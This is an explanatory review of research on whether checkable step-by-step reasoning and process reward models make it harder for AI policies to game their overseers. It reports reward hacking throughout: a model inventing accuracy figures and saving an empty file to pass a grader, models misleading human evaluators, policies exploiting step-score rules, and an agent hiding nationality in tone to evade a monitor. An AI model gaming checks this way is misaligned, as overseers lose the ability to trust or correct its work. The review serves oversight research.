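# Whether Checkable Intermediate Reasoning Raises the Cost of Gaming AI Oversight

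## What counts as gaming an overseer, and what would make it costlier?

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces, so that people can train the system towards good outputs and reject bad ones. Language models get much of their later training through reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes an answer. A *checker*, which can be a person, another model, or a program such as a suite of software tests, judges the answer. That verdict is turned into a score, called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer can also use a checker to steer outputs without any training, by sampling many answers and keeping the one that scores highest, a method called best-of-N.

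A higher score does not always mean better work. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave language models a sandboxed computer and a set of data-processing jobs. One job had five stages, ending with training a small prediction model and reporting its accuracy. The program that graded submissions checked only for a report containing three accuracy figures and a file with the trained model's name. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, read the grading program and inferred that it never opened the model file. It then made up plausible figures and saved an empty file. The submission passed every automated check, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed it. If the grading program had supplied the reward during training, it would have made this behaviour more common.

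*Gaming*, or reward hacking, means raising the checker's score without doing better at the task the score stands for. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that this doesn't require a plan, because keeping the high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate a system on its checker's mistakes. In one working product, an automatic revision of a model's instructions raised a judge's approval of the model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had picked up vocabulary the judge tended to approve, but the system was no more precise at finding defects, which was its job.

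### Checking answers and checking steps

In such cases, the checker looked at too little. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that a checker must look up the source to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that this step takes the most effort. One proposed remedy is to require the policy to provide something that a checker with limited time can test.

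*Outcome supervision* rewards only the final answer, while *process supervision* rewards the steps that lead to it. The hope is that steps are easier to check than answers. Someone who cannot tell whether the last line of a forty-line derivation is true may still be able to tell whether line twelve follows from line eleven. A policy that must show its steps also has to include a false one to make a false answer look derived, and the checker can try to catch that step. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract, which is too expensive to read in full for a single training label. A protocol that settled the contract's correctness with a handful of human judgments would make training on such tasks affordable.

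There are good reasons to doubt that checkable intermediate reasoning makes gaming harder. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are hard to game when the outcome checker is trustworthy, as when a program compares a sum with its known answer, whereas step scores usually come from process reward models, which are trained and fallible. Reasoning that anyone can read may also be hard to check. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) observes that deciding whether each step is valid may take human experts or formal verification. Process supervision is therefore most useful when there is no reliable test of the answer and the steps are small enough to judge. How many tasks meet both conditions is an empirical question.

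### What training did to human checkers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that training can defeat a human checker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgments of outputs, train a *reward model* to imitate them, and train the policy against the reward model, which stands in for the human checker for most of the training. Wen and colleagues distinguished whether an output was correct, whether a person with limited time thought it was correct, and how highly the reward model scored it. They then examined how training a policy on the reward model's scores affected both correctness and human judgments of correctness.

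The study used two tasks. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Two reward models scored its output, one built from judgments of such arguments and the other from general human preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs for algorithmic puzzles. It was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people checking these programs wrote only two or three simple tests. Thirty-five hired readers and ten programming students then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an output.

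| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

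Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The model trained on question answering invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. The model trained on programming wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' errors, since the student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

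Later work limits the conclusions this experiment can support. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story in the question task. The policy received only the opening, cut to fewer than 500 tokens (word fragments), and in about 86 to 88% of cases this did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they used a newer model, gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, and used step-by-step reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the gaming disappeared. When they restored the truncation but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original team replied that they had limited the information by design, since real evaluators can't read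 everything either.

Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings and ran no human study. In the programming task they found milder truncation, affecting about a third of the problems. The table therefore still records how people judged these particular models, but it is poor evidence that RLHF with adequate information has the same effect, or one of the same size. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) still gives reason for concern, because it found that RLHF raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the frequency of misleading language. But the repaired experiment suggests that the original policy learned to persuade because it had almost no other way to raise its score. It mostly lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model could not identify that answer. When the repair made it possible to score higher honestly, training led the policy to do so.

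### Soundness and completeness

In theoretical computer science, an *interactive proof* is a process in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier has *completeness* if it accepts true claims that the prover argues honestly, and *soundness* if it rejects false claims whatever the prover tries. A useful verifier needs both, because it could be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. Good protocols nearly achieve both. For one family of tasks, *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) derives a probability of at most e⁻¹⁶ (about one in nine million) that the verifier accepts a false claim, and a probability below one in ten billion that it rejects an honest proof.

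The most important words are "whatever the prover tries". *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that bound false acceptance for every prover strategy from those that bound only average error over some collection of tasks. A checker's benchmark accuracy is the second kind of average. A training run selects for outputs that fool the checker, but benchmark accuracy is measured on outputs that nobody selected that way.

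A language model also does not become sound just by acting as the verifier. In theory, if a false claim passes one round of questioning with probability at most *q*, it passes *T* independent rounds with probability at most *q*ᵀ, so repetition reduces errors. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested this setup with ordinary language models in both roles. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the answers the verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected. The verifier did not know enough to ask questions that would expose mistakes.

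### Four measures of cost

Real checkers are useful but not fully sound, so it helps to ask how hard they are to beat. Four measures recur below, and the right-hand column gives the honest figure to set beside each.

| Measure | Definition | Honest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Chance that the checker accepts one false output | Chance that one honest attempt is right and the checker accepts it |
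| Search cost | Attempts or computation needed to find a false output that the checker accepts | Attempts or computation needed to find a right one |
| Refutation cost | Computation an honest critic needs to expose a false argument, compared with what it took to make | Computation needed to solve the task and argue for the true answer |
| Divergence point | Amount of training or selection after which the checker's score keeps rising while true performance falls | Amount of training needed to learn the task |

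The pass rate has to be measured on the errors a policy actually makes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording how often a checker accepts the worker's own mistakes, since a checker can do well on planted errors but badly on real ones.

Chen and colleagues distinguish protocols that hold against a cheater with unlimited computing power from those that hold only against a cheater limited to practical (polynomial) running time. In the weaker kind, a false proof that the verifier would accept may well exist, and the protection comes from the difficulty of finding it. But a cheater may need to find it only once. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), models played ten word games in a row, with memory of the earlier games and with the solution in a hidden file. The models often needed several games to discover the file, but after a model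 first read it, it almost always did so again. A training update can have the same effect as that memory, by making a successful trick more likely on every later task.

The effort needed to refute an argument matters when a second model attacks it, as in debate. Chen and colleagues note that the original proposal for debate assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If a false argument takes a minute to make and a year to expose, the honest side loses in practice even though it is right.

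The divergence point has the longest experimental record. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by letting one large "gold" reward model stand for the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised a policy against the proxies, and watched the gold score. It rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they began. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

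R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α reflects the early gains and β the later damage. The peak falls at d = α/2β, and more selection beyond that point makes the output worse. For reinforcement learning the fit was R(d) = d(α − β log d), with the peak where log d = α/β − 1. Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores. The two methods use up distance at very different rates, so *d* can't serve to compare one with the other.

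Some runs have no such peak. Wahi gives the simplest reason, which is that a checker that adds the same constant to every score gets them all wrong but still ranks the outputs perfectly, so selecting on its scores does no harm. In other runs, true performance never improves. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a model for legal reasoning, during which the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over some 15,000 scored outputs while the true reward hovered around zero. That is gaming by any reasonable definition, even though true performance didn't fall. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports that the step at which detectable hacking takes over also differs between training recipes and between repeated runs, so a single run gives only a rough idea of when it will happen.

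### Costly compared with what?

Reward pushes a policy towards gaming only when gaming is easier than doing the task. Measuring how hard it is to cheat is therefore of little use without also measuring how hard the task is.

Thaman tested this directly by making the honest work harder and leaving the loopholes alone. The harder tasks had more data, decoys and tighter limits, which raised the median number of actions in a successful honest run from 12 to 23. The share of runs with an exploit rose in all thirteen models, which date from 2024 and 2025. It went from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rise for Claude is too small to mean much by itself, but a rise in all thirteen models is hard to put down to chance. Closing loopholes with stricter checks and restricted file access cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, and the success rate hardly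 changed (83.2% against 82.8%). Roth and colleagues also found more cheating in their games as the game got harder, and less as cheating got harder.

Simple arithmetic gives the same result without any change in the policy's habits. Suppose a policy solves a fraction α of its tasks, and a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction ε of wrong ones. By a formula in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), the share of accepted answers that are false is

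(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

Suppose the checker passes 1% of false solutions (ε = 1%, an invented figure). If the policy solves half its tasks, about 1% of the accepted solutions are false. If it solves one in a thousand, 91% are false, even though the checker and ε are the same. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this pattern in code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Programs that passed a limited set of tests were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them, and extra attempts could not fix this. When they counted a false acceptance as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

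Requiring checkable reasoning also makes honest work take more effort, since an honest policy has to write out the steps. If the requirement triples the effort needed to cheat but quintuples the effort needed to work honestly, it makes gaming more attractive.

### An example with invented numbers

Every probability that describes a checker in this example is made up, to show how the measures behave.

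Suppose a checker accepts a certain kind of false output 1 time in 100. In 100 independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the checker accepts only 1 in 10,000, the chance falls to 1%. But training runs involve many more than 100 tries. The legal-reasoning run had about 15,000 scored outputs, and with that many tries, the chance of at least one acceptance is 78% even at the lower rate. A single acceptance gives training something to reinforce.

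Now suppose the checker reads the individual steps and catches each false one half the time, independently. A lie that needs five false steps passes with probability 0.5⁵, about 3%, but a lie that needs only one passes 50% of the time, however many true steps surround it. The protection therefore depends on how many false steps a lie needs, and a policy under training pressure will drift towards lies that need few. Checking steps can also reject honest arguments. If the checker mistakenly rejects 5% of true steps, a correct argument of twenty steps passes only 36% of the time, not far above the 19% for the same argument with one false step.

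The result of that calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. Suppose instead that the checker always catches half of all kinds of false step and never catches the other half. It still catches a random false step half the time, but a policy that has learned to use only the kinds it misses can include five or fifty of them and pass every time.

Adding judges doesn't help if the same false answers fool most of them. If a false answer has a 60% chance of fooling each judge, a majority vote of nine independent judges accepts it 73% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves more generally that false acceptance grows with the number of votes whenever most wrong answers fool most judges.

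Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often AI judges make the same errors. Nine leading models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labelled. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap in errors between two different kinds of judge. Nobody chose Kohli's sentence pairs to fool the panel, so nine judges would probably be equivalent to fewer than two independent votes against a policy whose training favours the cases they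 all miss.

Separate evidence seems to protect against gaming better than additional opinions do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of automatic monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes had to block 7.4% to be equally safe.

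## Does scoring each reasoning step make cheating harder?

Checking each step of a solution is one way to get more evidence from a single answer. People cannot read every line a policy writes during training, so developers train a *process reward model* (PRM) to do it. A PRM is a language model that reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the newest step, usually between 0 and 1. Whether a PRM makes cheating harder depends on how it scores text from a policy trained to get high scores from it.

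### How a PRM learns to score steps

Developers start with solutions split into steps and attach a label to each step. In the procedure that *AutoPRM* (2024) describes, annotators look for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that puts the right answer out of reach until someone revises it. They mark the steps before that point as correct and the later ones as incorrect. The PRM then learns to predict the labels. If yᵢ is the label of step *i* (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and rᵢ is the PRM's score, training minimises

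−Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)],

which penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several. Math-Shepherd, an early automatic method, has a model finish a partial solution many times and counts how often the result is right. *LeanPRM* itself gets its labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check.

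*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates step labels into those for *correctness*, which record whether a step is valid, and those for *value*, which estimate how likely the step is to lead to the right answer. A true but useless remark has little value, while a false step can have high value if later steps tend to repair it.

### Turning step scores into one reward

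Many training methods need a single number for the whole solution, so developers have to combine the step scores. Suppose a coat costs £40, and a shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. The customer pays £33. A policy writes:

1. 25% of £40 is £10.
2. The reduced price is £30.
3. The tax is 10% of £40, which is £4.
4. The total is £34.

The third step is wrong. The table applies four common rules to this solution, to the same solution with six true but pointless steps added before the last line, to a correct solution, and to a single sentence stating that the problem will now be solved. All the step scores are invented.

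| | Flawed solution | Flawed solution, padded | Correct solution | One empty sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores | 0.98, 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 | The same, plus six of 0.98 | 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Averaging the step scores lets padding hide the error. The last-step rule suits a PRM trained on value, because the final score should reflect all the earlier steps, but it fails here because the PRM judges the last line in isolation. The minimum and the product both keep the flawed solution's score low. None of the four rules penalises the empty sentence, because it contains no mistake.

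### Early results on choosing answers

Researchers made the first large comparisons of step and answer feedback to find out which produces better mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tried both on grade-school problems and measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer rested on faulty reasoning, which they called trace error. They improved on the previous best results, cutting wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7% and trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%. Feedback on answers alone was enough for accurate answers and needed fewer labels, but low trace error required feedback on steps or a reward model that approximated it.

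*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), about 95% of the data came from a second phase, in which the researchers ranked candidate solutions with the current PRM and sent the most convincing wrong ones for labelling. For each of 500 test problems, the finished PRM picked one of up to 1,860 solutions. Its picks were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

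This shows that a PRM can be a better judge of solutions written by a fixed model. Lightman and colleagues did not train that model against the PRM, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a policy adapts. Training can add to the mistakes a policy already makes, which are the only ones selection can pick out. Liu and colleagues find that in the later literature, too, PRMs often beat outcome reward models at choosing answers, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and gaming can be severe.

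### Three tests of increasing pressure

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested openly available process reward models (PRMs) under optimization pressure. The models were Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, with 7 billion. The Skywork PRMs estimate the chance of success, so the reward was the last step's score. The Qwen PRM is designed to detect the first error, so the reward was the lowest step score.

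In the first test, which involved no optimisation, the researchers edited existing solutions and recorded how the scores of the two larger PRMs changed. Rewording, padding, trimming and reordering made almost no difference, with average changes of 0.04 or less. Edits that broke the logic had uneven effects. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer matched it, lowered the average score by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. Planting a false assumption in the reasoning lowered it by 0.78 for Qwen but only 0.15 for Skywork. Deleting the question lowered it by 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork, so both PRMs often gave high scores to solutions even when the question was missing. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably detects when a solution belongs to a different question and that Qwen largely doesn't. But their average scores for that edit fell by 0.20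 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen, so it is doubtful that Skywork detects it better.

In the second test, the researchers used the PRMs' gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the score of flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They searched on eight solutions from the 2024 contest and tried the resulting strings on eight from 2025. With the small Skywork model, 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on the 2024 solutions and from 0.31 to 0.92 on the 2025 solutions. The strings consisted largely of connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35 at most, and Qwen's fell.

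The third test used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never got past 3 to 4%. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

To find out what the model had learned in the Skywork run, the researchers had its solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% survived rewording, but it can't have been much of an improvement in reasoning either, because so few answers were right. It seems to have come from elaborate, wrong mathematics that the PRM scored highly.

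### Why the minimum held in one test and failed in the next

Qwen's process reward model (PRM) had resisted the token search when each solution was scored by its weakest step. In the reinforcement learning run, however, the policy learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence is the answer's only step and contains no error, so the answer gets full marks.

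The two results are consistent because the attacks could change different things. The token search added text to a flawed solution but left the flawed steps in place, so they kept the minimum score low. A policy writes the whole solution, so it can leave out the flawed steps and every other step too. Taking the minimum makes a false step harder to hide, but it doesn't give the policy a reason to attempt the problem.

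Qwen may also be less resistant to the token search than it looks. The flawed solutions scored 0.66 on average before the attack, and 0.44 or lower with the best strings the search found. The search failed to improve on its starting point, but that doesn't show that no harmful string exists.

However, AIME problems are very hard for a policy of this size, so it could hardly raise its score by solving them correctly, much like the model that was not given the whole story in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The runs show that these PRMs do little to prevent gaming when the task is too hard for the policy, but not how they would perform with a policy that could solve a good share of the problems.

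### Inflating and collapsing the steps

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a more capable, 7-billion-parameter policy on more varied problems. Their PRM writes a short rationale for each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the answer. To create its training labels, they had a model verify each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step, without using the true answers. They then tried several ways of turning the PRM's output into a reward, and the policy found a different exploit for each weakness.

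One reward gave 60% of its weight to the final verdict and 40% to the share of steps marked correct:

reward = 0.6y + 0.4(k/n),

where *y* is the verdict (1 or 0), *k* the number of steps marked correct and *n* the total. The policy began to split simple operations into many small steps. One problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later on, with single additions spread over several lines. If one step is wrong in each version, the share of correct steps rises from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. But the training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), compares 16 solutions to the same problem and divides each one's lead over the average by the spread of the group. When all 16 receive the same verdict, the spread comes entirely from the step term, and a tiny difference can steer the whole update.

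Another reward divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, and the policy did the opposite, packing whole solutions into one step to earn the full 1/1. A third reward used only the PRM's final verdict, with no limits on format. The policy attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell to near zero.

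Fairly simple rules fixed that last exploit. The constrained reward counted the verdict only if the solution had exactly one answer section and one marked result, with nothing after them. The PRM had no access to the true answers, yet the policy trained with this reward averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one rewarded by a program that checked against those answers. However, its lead in the headline results was only one problem out of thirty on each of the two AIME exams.

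It is less clear that scoring the steps produced the gain, since this reward did not use the step marks directly. In a comparison on three of the benchmarks, accuracy was 33.5% with a checker that judged only the answer, 34.0% with one that also marked each step, and 41.1% with one that explained each mark. Most of the benefit came from the checker's written reasoning. Another variant used the step marks to ignore the reward wherever a step's mark disagreed with the outcome, and reached 44.0%. Without a penalty on extra steps, it also caused step inflation.

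### Training a PRM against an adversary

Another model might find a PRM's blind spots before a policy does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) sets up a game between a generator and a PRM. The generator alters a correct step from a textbook solution. It earns +1 if the altered step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM earns +1 for a right classification and −1 for a wrong one. A program decides whether the step is wrong by comparing its wording, names, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct ones, and the other half come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the PRM doesn't forget errors it has already learned to catch.

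The errors became harder to spot as training went on. In a problem about rolling a die, the generator first miscounted the odd faces, later misread the rules, and finally used an unweighted average of probabilities where it needed a weighted one. Juneja and colleagues report that models guided by the resulting PRM were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those guided by the best earlier PRM, but an unweighted average of their listed benchmark scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

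The PRM also worked well as a training reward. A 12-billion-parameter policy trained with it reached 86.8% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 80.0% when the policy was rewarded for correct final answers. True accuracy rose, so gaming can't have dominated that run. But these are final accuracies, so they don't show where the divergence point is.

The game also covers only one kind of cheating, a false step inserted into a sound solution. Neither step inflation nor the empty sentence that defeated Qwen's PRM contains a false step. The generator loses a point for writing something true, so the game doesn't train the PRM to penalize true statements that don't advance the solution. The trained PRM also accepted some false steps, such as a convergence test applied to a series that did not meet the test's conditions, and Jensen's inequality used where it does not hold. Juneja and colleagues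 suspect that their generator was too small to produce such errors.

### Using step scores only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* gives the PRM less authority. Under GRPO, a policy learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same reward. If the policy has a chance *p* of solving a problem, the probability that *G* independent attempts all get the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is close to 1 on very hard problems. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy got no reward on 45.6% of the problems in one dataset and 82.9% in a harder one.

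*VeriGate* bases the reward on the answers alone if a program finds at least one right and one wrong answer among the attempts. If every attempt fails, it uses a process reward model (PRM) and gives each step the sum of the PRM's scores from that step onwards. It then subtracts the group's average from each sum and divides by the group's spread, so shifting or rescaling all the sums equally has no effect on training. Adding a constant to every step's score does have an effect, because earlier steps have more scores left to sum and so their totals change more.

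The small policy's results show how much the gate matters. The first column gives scores on grade-school problems and the second on competition problems.

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of PRM scores | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Product of PRM scores, gated | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| Summed step scores, no gate | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| Summed step scores, gated (*VeriGate*) | 72.1% | 41.6% |

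Letting the process reward model (PRM) alone determine the reward did great damage, and *VeriGate*'s gate undid nearly all of it. The benefit over using no PRM is much smaller. An improved version of GRPO that rewards only final answers scored 44.4% on MATH-500, higher than *VeriGate*. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain on that benchmark was under one point.

A second PRM not used in training helped reveal the gaming. Solutions from a policy trained on the product of scores averaged 0.51 with the PRM used to train it and 0.03 with the second PRM. *VeriGate*'s solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14. But both policies answered correctly less than 2% of the time in this comparison, so the solutions that scored higher with the second PRM were no more likely to be correct.

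Summing the later scores also leaves room for cheating, because a solution with more steps gets a larger sum if the scores are positive. The proof that shifting every sum by the same amount is harmless doesn't cover a change in one solution's length. The gate limits how often this can matter, because the sum counts only when all the answers are wrong. But the gate needs a program that can recognise a right answer, so it can't work on tasks whose answers nobody can check easily, which is where overseers most need help.

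### Approving actions without rewarding their consequences

The exploits described so far occur within one piece of writing. An agent that acts over several turns can also use an early action to help a later one get past the checker. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*, where the undeserved reward requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. A "step" in this sense is an action or a turn, not a line of a derivation.

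In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's choice at step *i* earns credit for all the rewards that follow, rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, credits that choice only with

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead, but training never rewards the agent for what its action actually brings about later. An early action that secretly prepares a trick earns nothing for the trick, unless the overseer also thinks the action is a good idea.

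Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments. In the first two, they gave both methods the same step-by-step rewards, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards also counted toward earlier steps.

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, and a second model scored their validity. The first model then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training led to valid but trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. The measured reward was high and the score on hidden tests was low. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the hidden score higher.
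- **Loan applications.** A model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced summaries that passed the monitor and carried the nationality in their tone. The same finances sounded sound for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the agent's score, which shows that its decisions depended on it. The MONA agent did about as well as anyone could without that information.
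- **A camera and two boxes.** An agent on a grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, after which a camera ended the game. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with one box and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

The first two results are directly relevant to process supervision because the ordinary agents also had a checker scoring their steps. These agents still learned to cheat across steps. Scoring each step didn't help when the reward for a successful trick could also reinforce the earlier action that set it up.

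The source of the approval matters just as much. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment in the loan task with the result a frozen model got by finishing the task, the agent again learned to signal nationality through tone. Math-Shepherd labels steps in much the same way, by finishing the solution and checking the result. These labels take little human effort to produce, but using them in MONA would make the reward depend on later outcomes again.

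In these environments, the MONA agents mostly gave up reward they should not have had. The more serious loss would come in tasks where the best plan is one that no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a blunder, and MONA would probably not have learned it. The researchers do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they considered the risks still limited. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, an agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected result.

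The overseer in the camera experiment was also unusually good, because the researchers computed its approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with a trained classifier. In the original data for a neural-network version of the task, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs. Agents trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs. With Heath's best classifier, the agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that seldom finishes the task has had little chance to discover the trick with the camera, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer would prevent it.

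## Which mistakes in a checker does training exploit?

Almost every checker makes mistakes, but training exploits only some of them. A checker makes a lenient mistake when it accepts a wrong output and a strict mistake when it rejects a right one. Either kind can occur at random or depend on something the policy controls, such as the wording of an answer. Two checkers with the same error rate can therefore affect a policy very differently.

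### Random errors and predictable ones

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 20% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 20% of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong answer 0.2. Training still favours right answers, but the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.6. In general, the gap is

J = 1 − (rate of false acceptance) − (rate of false rejection).

In theory, learning slows as J falls, stops when J reaches zero and reverses when J is negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers in *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where the reward usually comes from a program that runs tests or compares an answer with a reference. The survey found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of the studies, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still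 improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed only 30%, a result the theory does not predict.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs, and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts at one problem. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model scored within one percentage point of what it achieved when trained with correct results, although the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up in training, so no trick could earn the reward reliably.

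*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers using a checker that made predictable errors. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the models stopped using that format and ended about as accurate as with a perfect checker, which gave 85.6%. When it accepted any answer containing a chosen word, the models learned to use the word. With "Certainly", they still did most of the arithmetic properly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With "python", they wrote imitation code that ended in an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. When a word earned the reward only half the time, the models did not adopt it. The false-acceptance rate at the start of training did not reliably predict these outcomes, because accuracy could still collapse when that rate was very low.

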